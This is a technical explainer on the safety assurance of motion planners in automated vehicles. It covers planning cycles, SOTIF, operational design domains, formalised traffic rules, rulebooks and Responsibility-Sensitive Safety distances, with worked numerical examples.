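# Safety assurance of motion planning in self-driving vehicles

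## What a motion planner does and what has to be shown about it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of a vehicle's driving within set conditions. Its motion planner decides where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds and how fast. The planner takes a description of the surroundings from other components and produces a trajectory, which is a path with a time or speed attached to each point. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that the planner's decisions are safe enough for the roads, weather and traffic in which the vehicle will drive. This is particularly difficult for planners because the software can run exactly as written and still put the vehicle on a collision course.

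Engineers divide the planning task in different ways. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists path, behaviour and motion planning as successive stages, while *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) places behaviour planning between choosing the route and calculating the trajectory. The link between the stages matters more than their names, because a decision to overtake is useless unless a drivable trajectory exists for it. A safety argument therefore has to cover both the manoeuvre and the trajectory.

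### One planning cycle

In *Integrating Higher-Order Dynamics and Roadway-Compliance into Constrained ILQR-based Trajectory Planning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated an automated car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in a lane 3.5 m wide. Thirty metres ahead, a parked vehicle took up 1.7 m of the lane, and another car was approaching in the opposite lane, also at 10 m/s. The automated car was 1.93 m wide and only 1.8 m of its lane was free, so it could not pass the parked vehicle without entering the oncoming car's lane.

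The cycle begins with the inputs. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical arrangement, from Baidu's open-source driving platform. A detailed map gives the lanes and traffic rules, localisation gives the car's position, and perception reports the parked vehicle and the oncoming one. A prediction module then estimates what other road users will do next. Here the simplest prediction is that the oncoming car will hold its lane and speed. The prediction is the least reliable input because it describes something that has not happened yet.

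The planner then chooses whether to go first, slow down and let the other car through, or stop behind the obstruction. Fan and colleagues' planner decides whether to nudge sideways, yield or overtake by making a rough search over sample points on the road. Another method ranks the rules of the road and, when it has to break one, breaks the least important. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), crossing a solid line ranks as worse than crossing a dashed one, and the planner gives up its desired speed and halts if it can still stop in time. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (2021) says that the vehicle should intrude on the other lane as little as possible and keep the ability to abort. In Li and colleagues' example, the car can brake at 5 m/s², which stops it from 10 m/s in 10 m. It therefore has about two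 seconds, minus the brakes' response time, before it can no longer stop short of the parked vehicle.

The planner then works out the trajectory. Li and colleagues treat this as an optimisation over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, a planning horizon of five seconds. If x<sub>k</sub> is the car's state at step k (position, heading, speed and so on) and u<sub>k</sub> the control input, the planner looks for the inputs that minimise

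Σ L(x<sub>k</sub>, u<sub>k</sub>) + L<sub>F</sub>(x<sub>N</sub>), subject to x<sub>k+1</sub> = f(x<sub>k</sub>, u<sub>k</sub>) and g(x<sub>k</sub>, u<sub>k</sub>) < 0.

The cost L penalises discomfort and straying from the lane centre, L<sub>F</sub> is the cost of the final state, f is a model of how the car moves, and g expresses the limits on what the steering and brakes can do, which lines the car may cross, and how close it may come to other vehicles. The algorithm enforces those limits by adding a cost that rises steeply near each limit but stays finite beyond it. The planner therefore penalises collisions heavily but does not rule them out, and a reviewer should ask what it does when no trajectory satisfies every limit.

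In the simulation, the car slowed to make way for the oncoming vehicle, shifted sideways and kept at least 0.4 m from both vehicles. That clearance implies that the car's side was about half a metre over the line as it passed.

Path and speed depend on each other, which complicates the calculation. Fan and colleagues give the example of a car and an obstacle moving towards each other, each at 10 m/s. In the first plan they would meet 40 m ahead of the car's current position, so the planner shifts the path sideways there and slows the car to 5 m/s. The slower car would meet the obstacle at 30 m instead, so the planner moves the shift to 30 m and lets the car speed up afterwards.

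Finally, the planner sends the trajectory to the controllers, which steer, accelerate and brake to follow it. In Li and colleagues' system, the controllers run 50 times a second. The planner runs every 100 ms with fresh inputs and takes about 20 ms on average. The car usually drives only the first tenth of a second or so of each five-second plan, about one metre at this speed, before the next plan replaces it.

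Planning cycles of around 100 ms are common. Fan and colleagues aimed for that reaction time, with a planning horizon of at least eight seconds or 200 m. Research vehicles can be quicker. *ZeloS* (2025) reports average cycles of 37.54 ms for planning and 5.43 ms for control. Averages are a poor guide to the worst case, though. More than 99.7% of ZeloS's control cycles met their 10 ms target, and the controller reused its previous solution for the rest. At 100 cycles a second, a 0.3% miss rate would mean one late cycle about every three seconds. Reusing a solution covers a short delay, but *Receding Fixed-Horizon Optimization for Near-Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning and Control* (2025) warns of temporary loss of vehicle control if the last set of commands runs out before planning finishes.

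### Conditions, planners and tests

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. An ODD might include daylight driving on two-way city streets with parked cars but exclude snow. It can also cover the system's own condition, such as its speed or the range of its sensors.

The behaviour of a rule-based planner, such as the two above, comes from hand-written rules, cost functions and constraints. Engineers can trace why such a planner braked, but they have to tune it for each kind of situation it may encounter.

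A learned planner's behaviour comes from a model trained on data or in simulation, typically by copying recorded human driving (imitation learning) or by trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning). Its code therefore has no specific line that makes the vehicle wait for an oncoming car.

Hybrid planners combine a learned model with hand-written rules or scoring. The model might generate several paths past a parked vehicle, and the rules discard those that come too close to it.

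An open-loop test compares planned trajectories with a recording without carrying them out, so small errors cannot build up, and the results can be misleading. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) presents sixteen rule-based planners built from textbook methods. The planner that drove best in simulation had an average error of 0.871 m relative to the human trajectory, while the planner that stayed closest to that trajectory had an average error of 0.735 m.

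In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices move the vehicle and so change what it faces next. The result depends heavily on how the other traffic is simulated. If the planner misjudges a gap, an oncoming car that replays a recording will hit the vehicle, whereas one that reacts may brake and prevent the collision that would have revealed the mistake.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The planning software might crash while the car is half a metre over the line, or a software error might delay the next trajectory. Both are faults, meaning that something has departed from its design. The ISO 26262 series of standards covers such faults under the name of functional safety.

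A planner can make an unsafe decision even when its code runs as written. Suppose it relies on the oncoming car holding 10 m/s, but the driver speeds up and the gap closes. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the heading "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can lead to unsafe behaviour. A triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes this weakness. Here the triggering condition is the other driver's acceleration, and the functional insufficiency is the planner's failure to leave a margin for it.

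A planner can miss its deadline because of a fault or a functional insufficiency. A programming error is a fault. If the planner is late because forty pedestrians are on the road and the calculation is too big for the processor, the cause is better described as a functional insufficiency, and ISO lists limited calculation performance among its examples of one.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Duplicate hardware protects against a failed component, but itemis, a software company, points out that a second camera of the same type has the same weakness as the first. Likewise, two computers running identical planning software on identical inputs will make the same bad decision. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* names this kind of sufficiency, rather than component reliability, as arguably the greatest barrier to safe automated driving.

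### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, labels known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios Area 3. These two areas need the most work.

| Scenario | On the narrow street | What assurance tries to do |
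|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The oncoming car holds its speed and the planner waits for it | Confirm this by test, and again after each software change |
| Known, hazardous (Area 2) | The oncoming driver speeds up during the pass | Improve the planner or restrict the ODD, then show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown, hazardous (Area 3) | A combination of events that nobody has thought to test | Search for it, and show that what remains undiscovered is rare enough |
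| Unknown, not hazardous | An unusual event that the planner happens to handle | Bring it into the known set when testing turns it up |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system. The scenario in which the oncoming driver accelerates leaves Area 2 once the planner allows for it, but may return with the next software version. Scenarios can also change area when testing reveals a hazard that already existed. The University of York recounts that Volvo had prepared its system for deer and elk, then began testing in Australia in 2017 and found that the system could not handle the movements of kangaroos.

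The two hazardous areas need different evidence. Engineers can list the known scenarios and test them one at a time. For the unknown ones, which they cannot list, they have to show that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe scenarios is "sufficiently low", as ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* puts it.

### Performance and robustness

A developer has to show that a planner performs adequately in ordinary driving across the whole ODD, which includes getting past parked vehicles, merging, turning and obeying the rules without alarming anyone. The developer also has to show that the planner is robust, meaning that its behaviour stays safe when inputs, predictions or surroundings are worse than expected.

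A planner that performs well in some conditions can still fail in others. *Connecting the Dots* (2023) tested a planner on passing a box in the road with oncoming traffic. When the system detected that traffic late, the car swerved back into its own lane, hit the box and dragged it along. A test in which detection always came on time would have missed this failure. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners, which scored between 84 and 94 out of 100 on a standard set of simulated drives but only between 34 and 73 on streets in cities new to them.

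A planner can look robust by stopping behind every parked car. It will hit very little, but it fails at its task because it strands its passengers and blocks the street. Fan and colleagues call this the conflict between safety and "passability". *Connecting the Dots* records an example in which the costs of backing up to go around a box and of heading for the goal cancelled out, and the car stood still for the rest of the run. In one of Canevaro and colleagues' scenarios, most of the planners failed to use the opposite lane to pass parked vehicles.

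Driving more cautiously is not always safer either. In the new cities, with replayed traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions in 89.25% of scenarios while covering about half the distance that the human driver had. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, had the same collision figure and covered 83%. Look found that when another car steered at the vehicle, a slower planner was sometimes hit where a faster one had already gone by. Stopping is appropriate as a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue safely, but it is inadequate as a way of driving. Any collision figure for a planner should therefore be reported with a progress figure.

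### Why planner evidence is hard to isolate

The planner in a real vehicle works from an estimate of the scene. If the car hits the oncoming vehicle, perception may have reported that vehicle late, prediction may have got its speed wrong, or the planner may have chosen a poor manoeuvre despite accurate information. Crash figures for whole vehicles combine all of these causes. ISO 21448 allows for this by treating the verification of sensing, planning and actuation separately, before the verification of the integrated system.

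Researchers often test a planner on ground truth, the exact positions of everything in the scene. This keeps perception errors from being counted against the planner, but it doesn't test how the planner copes with the errors it will meet on the road. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, generated realistic detection mistakes and fed them to an imitation-learning planner, whose collision rate rose by up to 85%. This was a deliberate stress test, so the figure shows how fragile the planner can be, not how often it would fail. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) had already found that simulation measures a planner's collision rate more reliably with realistic noise than with perfect inputs.

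Look instead kept the perception system and swapped the planner. It tested UniAD, a model that learns the whole task from camera images to trajectory. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 simulated runs. Look's best textbook planner, using the same detections and forecasts, completed the route in 31 of those runs, and Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131 of the 182 runs, both planners hit a car, and the cause remains unknown. Running both planners on the simulator's true positions might have identified the cause in many of these cases, but Look did not do so.

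Tests that swap a planner's inputs suggest that perception explains less of its performance than one might expect. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the planner PLUTO's score fell only from 64.74 to 61.37 when features from VAD, a camera-based model, replaced its ground-truth inputs. VAD's own score rose by about 4 points, from 44.31 to 48.76, when it was given ground truth, and by about 12 points with changes to its modelling and training. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. On long routes, three planners with ground truth scored 72 to 75, while the best sensor-based system scored 53.6. But those systems differ in much besides their inputs, so the gap is weaker evidence about perception than the swap. Both results can hold, because long routes give small errors more time to accumulate.

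A planner can fail to use good perception. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes this failure in driving models that reason in language. In these cases, the model contains evidence of the hazard and can produce a safe response, but the evidence has too little effect on the planned motion.

A planner's score depends on the controller it was tested with as well as on the perception that fed it. In *RAD-LAD* (2026), a better controller improved a learned planner's closed-loop performance by 4.07% with no change to the planner.

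## Turning the design domain into requirements on the planner

An ODD sets the conditions for driving but doesn't specify what the planner must do in them, so a developer can't test "drives on freeways" directly. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, argue that a developer needs a list of required behaviours to connect the ODD to the tests, because without one, testers have nothing to measure coverage against. Traffic law and assumptions about other drivers add further requirements, some of which conflict.

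### Writing down the ODD

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for a hierarchy of operating conditions. The hierarchy's main branches are scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and fog) and dynamic elements (traffic).

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published its own taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) describes the 2025 edition of PAS 1883 as practical guidance on applying ISO 34503, without the content that ISO has superseded. The new edition also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, according to BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025).

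Test software cannot easily use an ODD written as prose. ASAM, an industry standards body, therefore publishes OpenODD, a data model that engineers can fill in as a spreadsheet or YAML, a plain-text data format. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote the ISO hierarchy as code. Their template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 m, so it would reject the 3.5 m lane of the narrow street described earlier. Engineers also have to choose left-hand or right-hand traffic, because the template has no default. The sample ODD sets "temporary lane marking" to false, which keeps the vehicle out of many roadworks.

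Engineers will forget to mention some conditions, so the format needs a default for them. A restrictive definition, which Skoglund and colleagues use, limits the ODD to what the engineers listed, while a permissive definition includes everything they did not exclude. The restrictive form suits a safety argument better because it keeps the vehicle from driving in conditions the engineers forgot, which the permissive form would allow.

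Andreas Richter of Volkswagen told an ASAM seminar in 2026 that the industry is not always clear about the terms ODD, taxonomy, service area and scenarios, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes the ODD (the conditions the vehicle can handle) from the target operational domain (the conditions in which it is meant to run). A developer should compare the two to find any conditions the vehicle will meet but was not designed for.

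### From an ODD entry to a testable requirement

Shinde and colleagues start from a six-layer description of the road, with one layer for temporary modifications, and combine the layers with 21 behaviours, eight of them for highways. The entry "freeway with temporary lane closures" calls for at least four of those eight: changing lane, obeying the reduced speed limit, keeping a following distance, and responding to drivers who cut in because they have to merge too.

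A behaviour becomes testable when it has stated conditions and pass criteria. For a lane change, Shinde and colleagues specify a three-lane highway with 3.6 m lanes, at night, in rain, with a road friction coefficient of 0.6. An obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane, and another car is cutting into the target lane with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, meaning the two vehicles would collide in 1.5 seconds if neither changed course or speed. To pass, the vehicle must keep a minimum time to collision, raised by an illustrative 20% for rain and darkness, stay under a limit on sideways acceleration, and settle near the centre of the new lane within three seconds of finishing the lane change. If the minimum time to collision is above 1.5 seconds, the planner has to wait for the other car.

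A requirement for the lane closure could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> When cones close the vehicle's lane on a dry or wet divided freeway and the vehicle is traveling at up to 20 m/s, the planner shall move into the open lane before the first cone whenever a safe gap is available. A gap is safe if the distances to the cars ahead and behind are at least those given by the safe-distance formula. If no safe gap appears, the planner shall stop the vehicle at least 5 m before the first cone, braking at no more than 3 m/s².

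A planner that stops at every closure would violate the first sentence, and one that forces its way in would violate the second. The last sentence also creates a requirement on perception. Stopping from 20 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 67 m. A half-second response adds 10 m and the margin adds 5 m, so perception must report the cones from at least 82 m away. Each extra second spent looking for a gap adds 20 m to that distance.

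Regulators are taking a similar approach. The documents for the United Nations' planned rules on automated driving include a January 2026 annex on deriving behavioural competencies and scenarios from the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

### Making traffic rules precise

Traffic law is another source of requirements, but its wording is often too vague for a program to check. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) rewrote the rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, but it cannot express how long something lasts, as *TR2MTL* (2024) points out. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic can express durations.

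Duration matters for a stop sign. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* has to stand still for one second before it moves on. In metric temporal logic, one could write this rule as

G( s → ( ¬c U G<sub>[0,1]</sub>(v = 0 ∧ ¬c) ) )

Here s means that the car is approaching a stop sign, c that it has crossed the line, and v is its speed. G means "always", U means "until", and G<sub>[0,1]</sub> means "throughout the next second". The formula means that whenever the car approaches a stop sign, it stays behind the line until it begins a stop there that lasts at least one second.

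Writing the formula requires decisions that the law leaves open, such as what counts as "approaching". The condition v = 0 also needs a small tolerance, because a noisy speed sensor may never read exactly zero. *TR2MTL* automates the translation with a language model, but a person still has to check that the formula matches the law.

Precise rules can still conflict. The stop-sign rule contradicts the same planner's minimum-speed rule, so the planner breaks the minimum-speed rule, which ranks lower. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalised rules to find such conflicts before a vehicle encounters them.

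### Settling conflicts with a priority order

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. If speeding were justified, the planner would then speed as little as possible.

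When the rules are completely ordered, the planner compares two trajectories on the highest-ranked rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. A shorter journey time therefore cannot make up for a collision, whereas it might in a weighted sum of costs. But a trivial difference on a high-ranking rule also outweighs a large one on a lower-ranking rule. Censi and colleagues limit this problem by scoring clearance with a threshold, beyond which extra distance from an obstacle does not improve the score.

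Their example of a blocked lane has four candidate trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No |
| d: cross the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

Censi and colleagues rank the blockage rule highest and the path length rule lowest. The best trajectory is c if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and b if that order is reversed. nuTonomy's planner produced both paths when the team swapped the order of the two rules.

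The narrow street has no room for trajectory b, so the planner must either cross the line or stay put. If blockage ranks above lane keeping, it crosses, but a no-collision rule at the top makes it wait until the oncoming car has passed. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* would instead stop at a solid line. Both orders are defensible, but the first breaks a traffic rule to make progress, and the second may leave the car stuck behind a van for hours.

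The order can also depend on the vehicle and the purpose of its trip. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may outrank the rule against driving into oncoming traffic.

How a planner ranks collisions can determine which vehicle the car hits. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. They limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions ranked equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second ranking reduces the company's liability but leads to a faster impact.

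Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices, and that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate. The number of rules makes this harder to do in public. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited ODD, and the team estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200.

### Assumptions about other road users

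The lane-closure requirement depends on a "safe gap", but no gap is safe against everything another driver could physically do, so the planner has to assume some limits. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in certain scenarios. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment published in May 2026 covers additional scenarios and types of road user. According to IEEE's *WG* page, the standard's scope excludes errors in perception and prediction, and the standard does not guarantee overall safety.

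Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns such assumptions into distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They started from common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance between them is

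d<sub>min</sub> = max{ 0, v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½a<sub>max,accel</sub>ρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + ρa<sub>max,accel</sub>)² / (2a<sub>min,brake</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>² / (2a<sub>max,brake</sub>) }

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v<sub>r</sub> | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v<sub>f</sub> | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a<sub>max,accel</sub> | Most the rear car may accelerate during its response time | 2 m/s² |
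| a<sub>min,brake</sub> | Least the rear car will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| a<sub>max,brake</sub> | Most the front car is assumed to brake | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up. The rear car travels 10.25 m before it reacts, reaching 21 m/s, and then needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The rear car therefore has to start at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m behind. If it can guarantee braking of 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the required gap to 22 m.

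If the gap falls below d<sub>min</sub>, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It must accelerate by no more than a<sub>max,accel</sub> during the response time, then brake by at least a<sub>min,brake</sub> until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The rear car then provably never hits the front car, because a collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and when the gap first becomes unsafe there is still just enough room for this response. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed or rolls backwards. Cars may drive side by side because a situation is dangerous under RSS only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains.

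The formula also assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car will. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can miss a crash when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would stop in a shorter distance. But the rear car closes in by about 1.9 m before its better brakes take effect, so the cars collide if the gap is smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case.

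For cars heading towards each other, RSS adds both stopping distances together. Suppose both cars on the narrow street are doing 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car that is over the line brakes at 5 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², they need to be about 43 m apart. This distance assumes that the oncoming driver brakes, so a driver who keeps accelerating instead can still cause a crash.

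### Who chooses the numbers

The two following distances above, 40 m and 22 m, are gaps of 2.0 and 1.1 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameters, because these values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Assuming the front car can brake harder makes the proof hold in more cases but makes the driving more timid. With no limit on that braking, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the 40 m distance increases to 65 m.

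Published values for response time and braking differ. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) cites an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², which gives 34 m at 20 m/s. A model in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), based on UN Regulation 157, brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, which would give 18 m in the RSS formula at the same speed.

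Companies have more influence than regulators in the IEEE working group. Its eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. The group's companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find suitable values.

It makes sense to treat the parameters differently. A developer can measure how hard its own vehicle brakes, and should have to prove that figure for the worst surface in the ODD. Braking at 6 m/s² on a level road needs a friction coefficient of about 0.61, slightly more than the 0.6 in Shinde and colleagues' wet-road test. A developer whose ODD includes that road therefore cannot use the 22 m gap there. The figure for how hard another vehicle may brake is a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, and this parameter has the strongest case for regulation.

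### Is RSS too cautious, and does it need perfect perception?

Merging shows why people call RSS too cautious. In the lane-closure example, the car behind in the open lane has a human driver. If that driver's response time is 1.5 seconds and the other values are unchanged, RSS requires a gap of at least 73 m behind the merging vehicle. Gaps that long are rare in dense traffic, so the vehicle may end up stopped at the cones.

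Tuning the parameters to ordinary human driving doesn't solve this. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews calibration studies which found that values matching average drivers may be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues give safe distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car can brake. The distance is 40.5 m for a typical pair with good brakes on a good surface.

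Koopman and colleagues respond by dividing the ODD into many small domains, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for the worst case in each. The vehicle needs huge gaps only where ice is plausible. This keeps the proofs but, as they acknowledge, moves the uncertainty into the choice of which small domain applies. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed one of the three researchers. Hasuo describes an extension that allows swerving as well as braking, which permits shorter gaps, and *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites a version that reduces margins according to the risk in each situation.

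The objection about perception is harder to answer because the formula takes positions and speeds as known. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s and the gap by 2 m, the measured gap needs to be 45 m rather than 40 m. A variant called perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS replaces the single estimate with a range of possible scenes and looks for actions that are safe in all of them. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, the confidence attached to the perception output then becomes a lower bound on the probability that those actions are safe. The guarantee therefore depends on that confidence being accurate, and the range of scenes may not include a car that perception misses altogether.

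Each RSS rule covers one kind of scenario and needs its own proof, and Hasuo thinks a comprehensive set would take enormous effort. A partial set is still useful for specifying gaps and checking trajectories at run time.

### How requirements go wrong

An ODD description may leave out how other drivers behave, which matters when setting requirements on the planner. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposed correcting the UN's draft safety-case text on the grounds that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. Two cities can have identical ODD entries for lanes, weather and traffic density while drivers in one routinely cut in at half the distance common in the other. A gap requirement derived in the calmer city would seem to apply in the second because the entries match, but it would fail there.

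Two rules may also be left unranked. Censi and colleagues allow this so that developers keep some freedom where the choice does not matter. In the blocked-lane example, leaving clearance and lane keeping unranked makes b and c equally acceptable, so the choice between them depends on the planner's code. If nobody meant to leave that choice open, the car may cross a solid line or pass close to a parked van only because of a software default. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that Censi and colleagues list every complete order compatible with a partial one. A reviewer can use the same list to check whether any permitted order leads to unacceptable driving.

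Finally, the vehicle may be unable to tell that it has left its ODD. If the ODD excludes ice, for example, the car cannot measure the friction of the road ahead and may detect ice only by braking on it. At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at just 1 m/s² needs a gap of over 200 m behind one braking at 8 m/s² on a dry patch. A car following at 40 m that detects the ice on arrival is already too close. Koopman and colleagues recommend acting on what the vehicle can observe beforehand, such as near-freezing air and a bridge on the map, and testing the brakes occasionally to confirm that they still work. "No ice" then becomes a testable requirement that, below a stated temperature and after recent rain or snow, the planner shall slow down and lengthen its following distance before it reaches a bridge.

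## Designing the planner to tolerate errors in what it sees, predicts and assumes

A planner's measurements, predictions and assumptions always contain some error, and occasionally a large one. A designer can leave a margin for the error, keep a backup plan available, or slow the car enough that the error does no harm. All of these take up road space or time, so it helps to find out first which errors the planner cannot tolerate.

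### Finding the weak points of one planner

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, did this for a planner meant for German motorways at up to 130 km/h. Like Li and colleagues' planner on the narrow street, this planner uses model predictive control (MPC). It optimises a plan using a model of the car's motion, drives only the beginning of that plan, then plans again.

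Every 50 ms, the motorway planner looks for the lane choices n<sub>t</sub> and commands u<sub>t</sub> that minimise

ℓ<sub>s</sub>(s<sub>N</sub>) + Σ [ ℓ<sub>e</sub>(e<sub>t</sub>, n<sub>t</sub>) + ℓ<sub>o</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>t</sub>) + ℓ<sub>u</sub>(u<sub>t</sub>) ]

subject to x<sub>t+1</sub> = f(x<sub>t</sub>, u<sub>t</sub>), u<sub>t</sub> ∈ U, x<sub>t</sub> ∈ X<sup>safe</sup>, x<sub>t</sub> ∈ X<sup>rules</sup> and x<sub>N</sub> ∈ X<sup>final</sup>.

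| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>s</sub> | Rewards distance covered along the road, s |
| ℓ<sub>e</sub> | Penalises sideways distance, e, from the centre of the chosen lane |
| ℓ<sub>o</sub> | Pushes the car away from obstacles |
| ℓ<sub>u</sub> | Penalises heavy or abrupt use of steering and drive torque |
| f | Vehicle model with six state variables and a simple, linear model of the tyres |
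| U | What the steering, engine and brakes can do |
| X<sup>safe</sup> | No collisions, and tyre forces within the range where the tyre model holds |
| X<sup>rules</sup> | Traffic rules and passenger comfort |
| X<sup>final</sup> | The plan ends at a standstill, or in a state from which the car can safely brake to one |

The horizon N is 120 steps, or six seconds. In an emergency the planner may relax the rule and comfort limits but never the safety limits. The condition on the final state is meant to ensure that if a valid plan exists in this cycle, one will also exist in the next (recursive feasibility).

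Conrad and Schildbach then worked through the ODD, the system architecture, the connected modules, the solver's outputs and extreme parameter values, asking at each point what could make this planner unsafe with no fault present. They found 14 functional insufficiencies and 40 triggering conditions, among them these:

| Triggering condition | Weakness it exposes | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary queue just beyond the horizon | The car is going too fast to stop within six seconds | Cap the speed in the ODD |
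| Sudden loss of grip | No feasible trajectory, or one the real tyres cannot follow | Exclude temperatures below 4 °C; switch to a better tyre model |
| A wild boar crosses the road | Too little time to compute a plan, or no collision-free plan | Allow extra computing time; drive only where there is a game fence |
| Unclear right of way where lanes merge | Excessive caution, even deadlock | Model how other drivers respond to the car |
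| A car following too closely | The planner ignores it and may brake hard in front of it | Penalise hard braking; include the distance behind in the cost |
| Side wind or broken lane markings | The planner and the tracking controller work against each other and the car oscillates | Keep the first four steps of the previous plan fixed |

The speed cap is v<sub>max</sub> = N · a · t<sub>s</sub>, where N is the number of steps in the planning horizon, t<sub>s</sub> is the 50 ms step and a is the braking available on the worst permitted road. With a six-second horizon, 130 km/h requires braking at 6 m/s², slightly more than is possible on Shinde and colleagues' wet road. The original ODD allowed friction as low as 0.15, which would lower the cap to about 32 km/h. The formula leaves out the time before braking starts. Fixing the first four steps of each plan delays any reaction by 200 ms, or 7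 m at 130 km/h, and raises the braking requirement to about 6.2 m/s².

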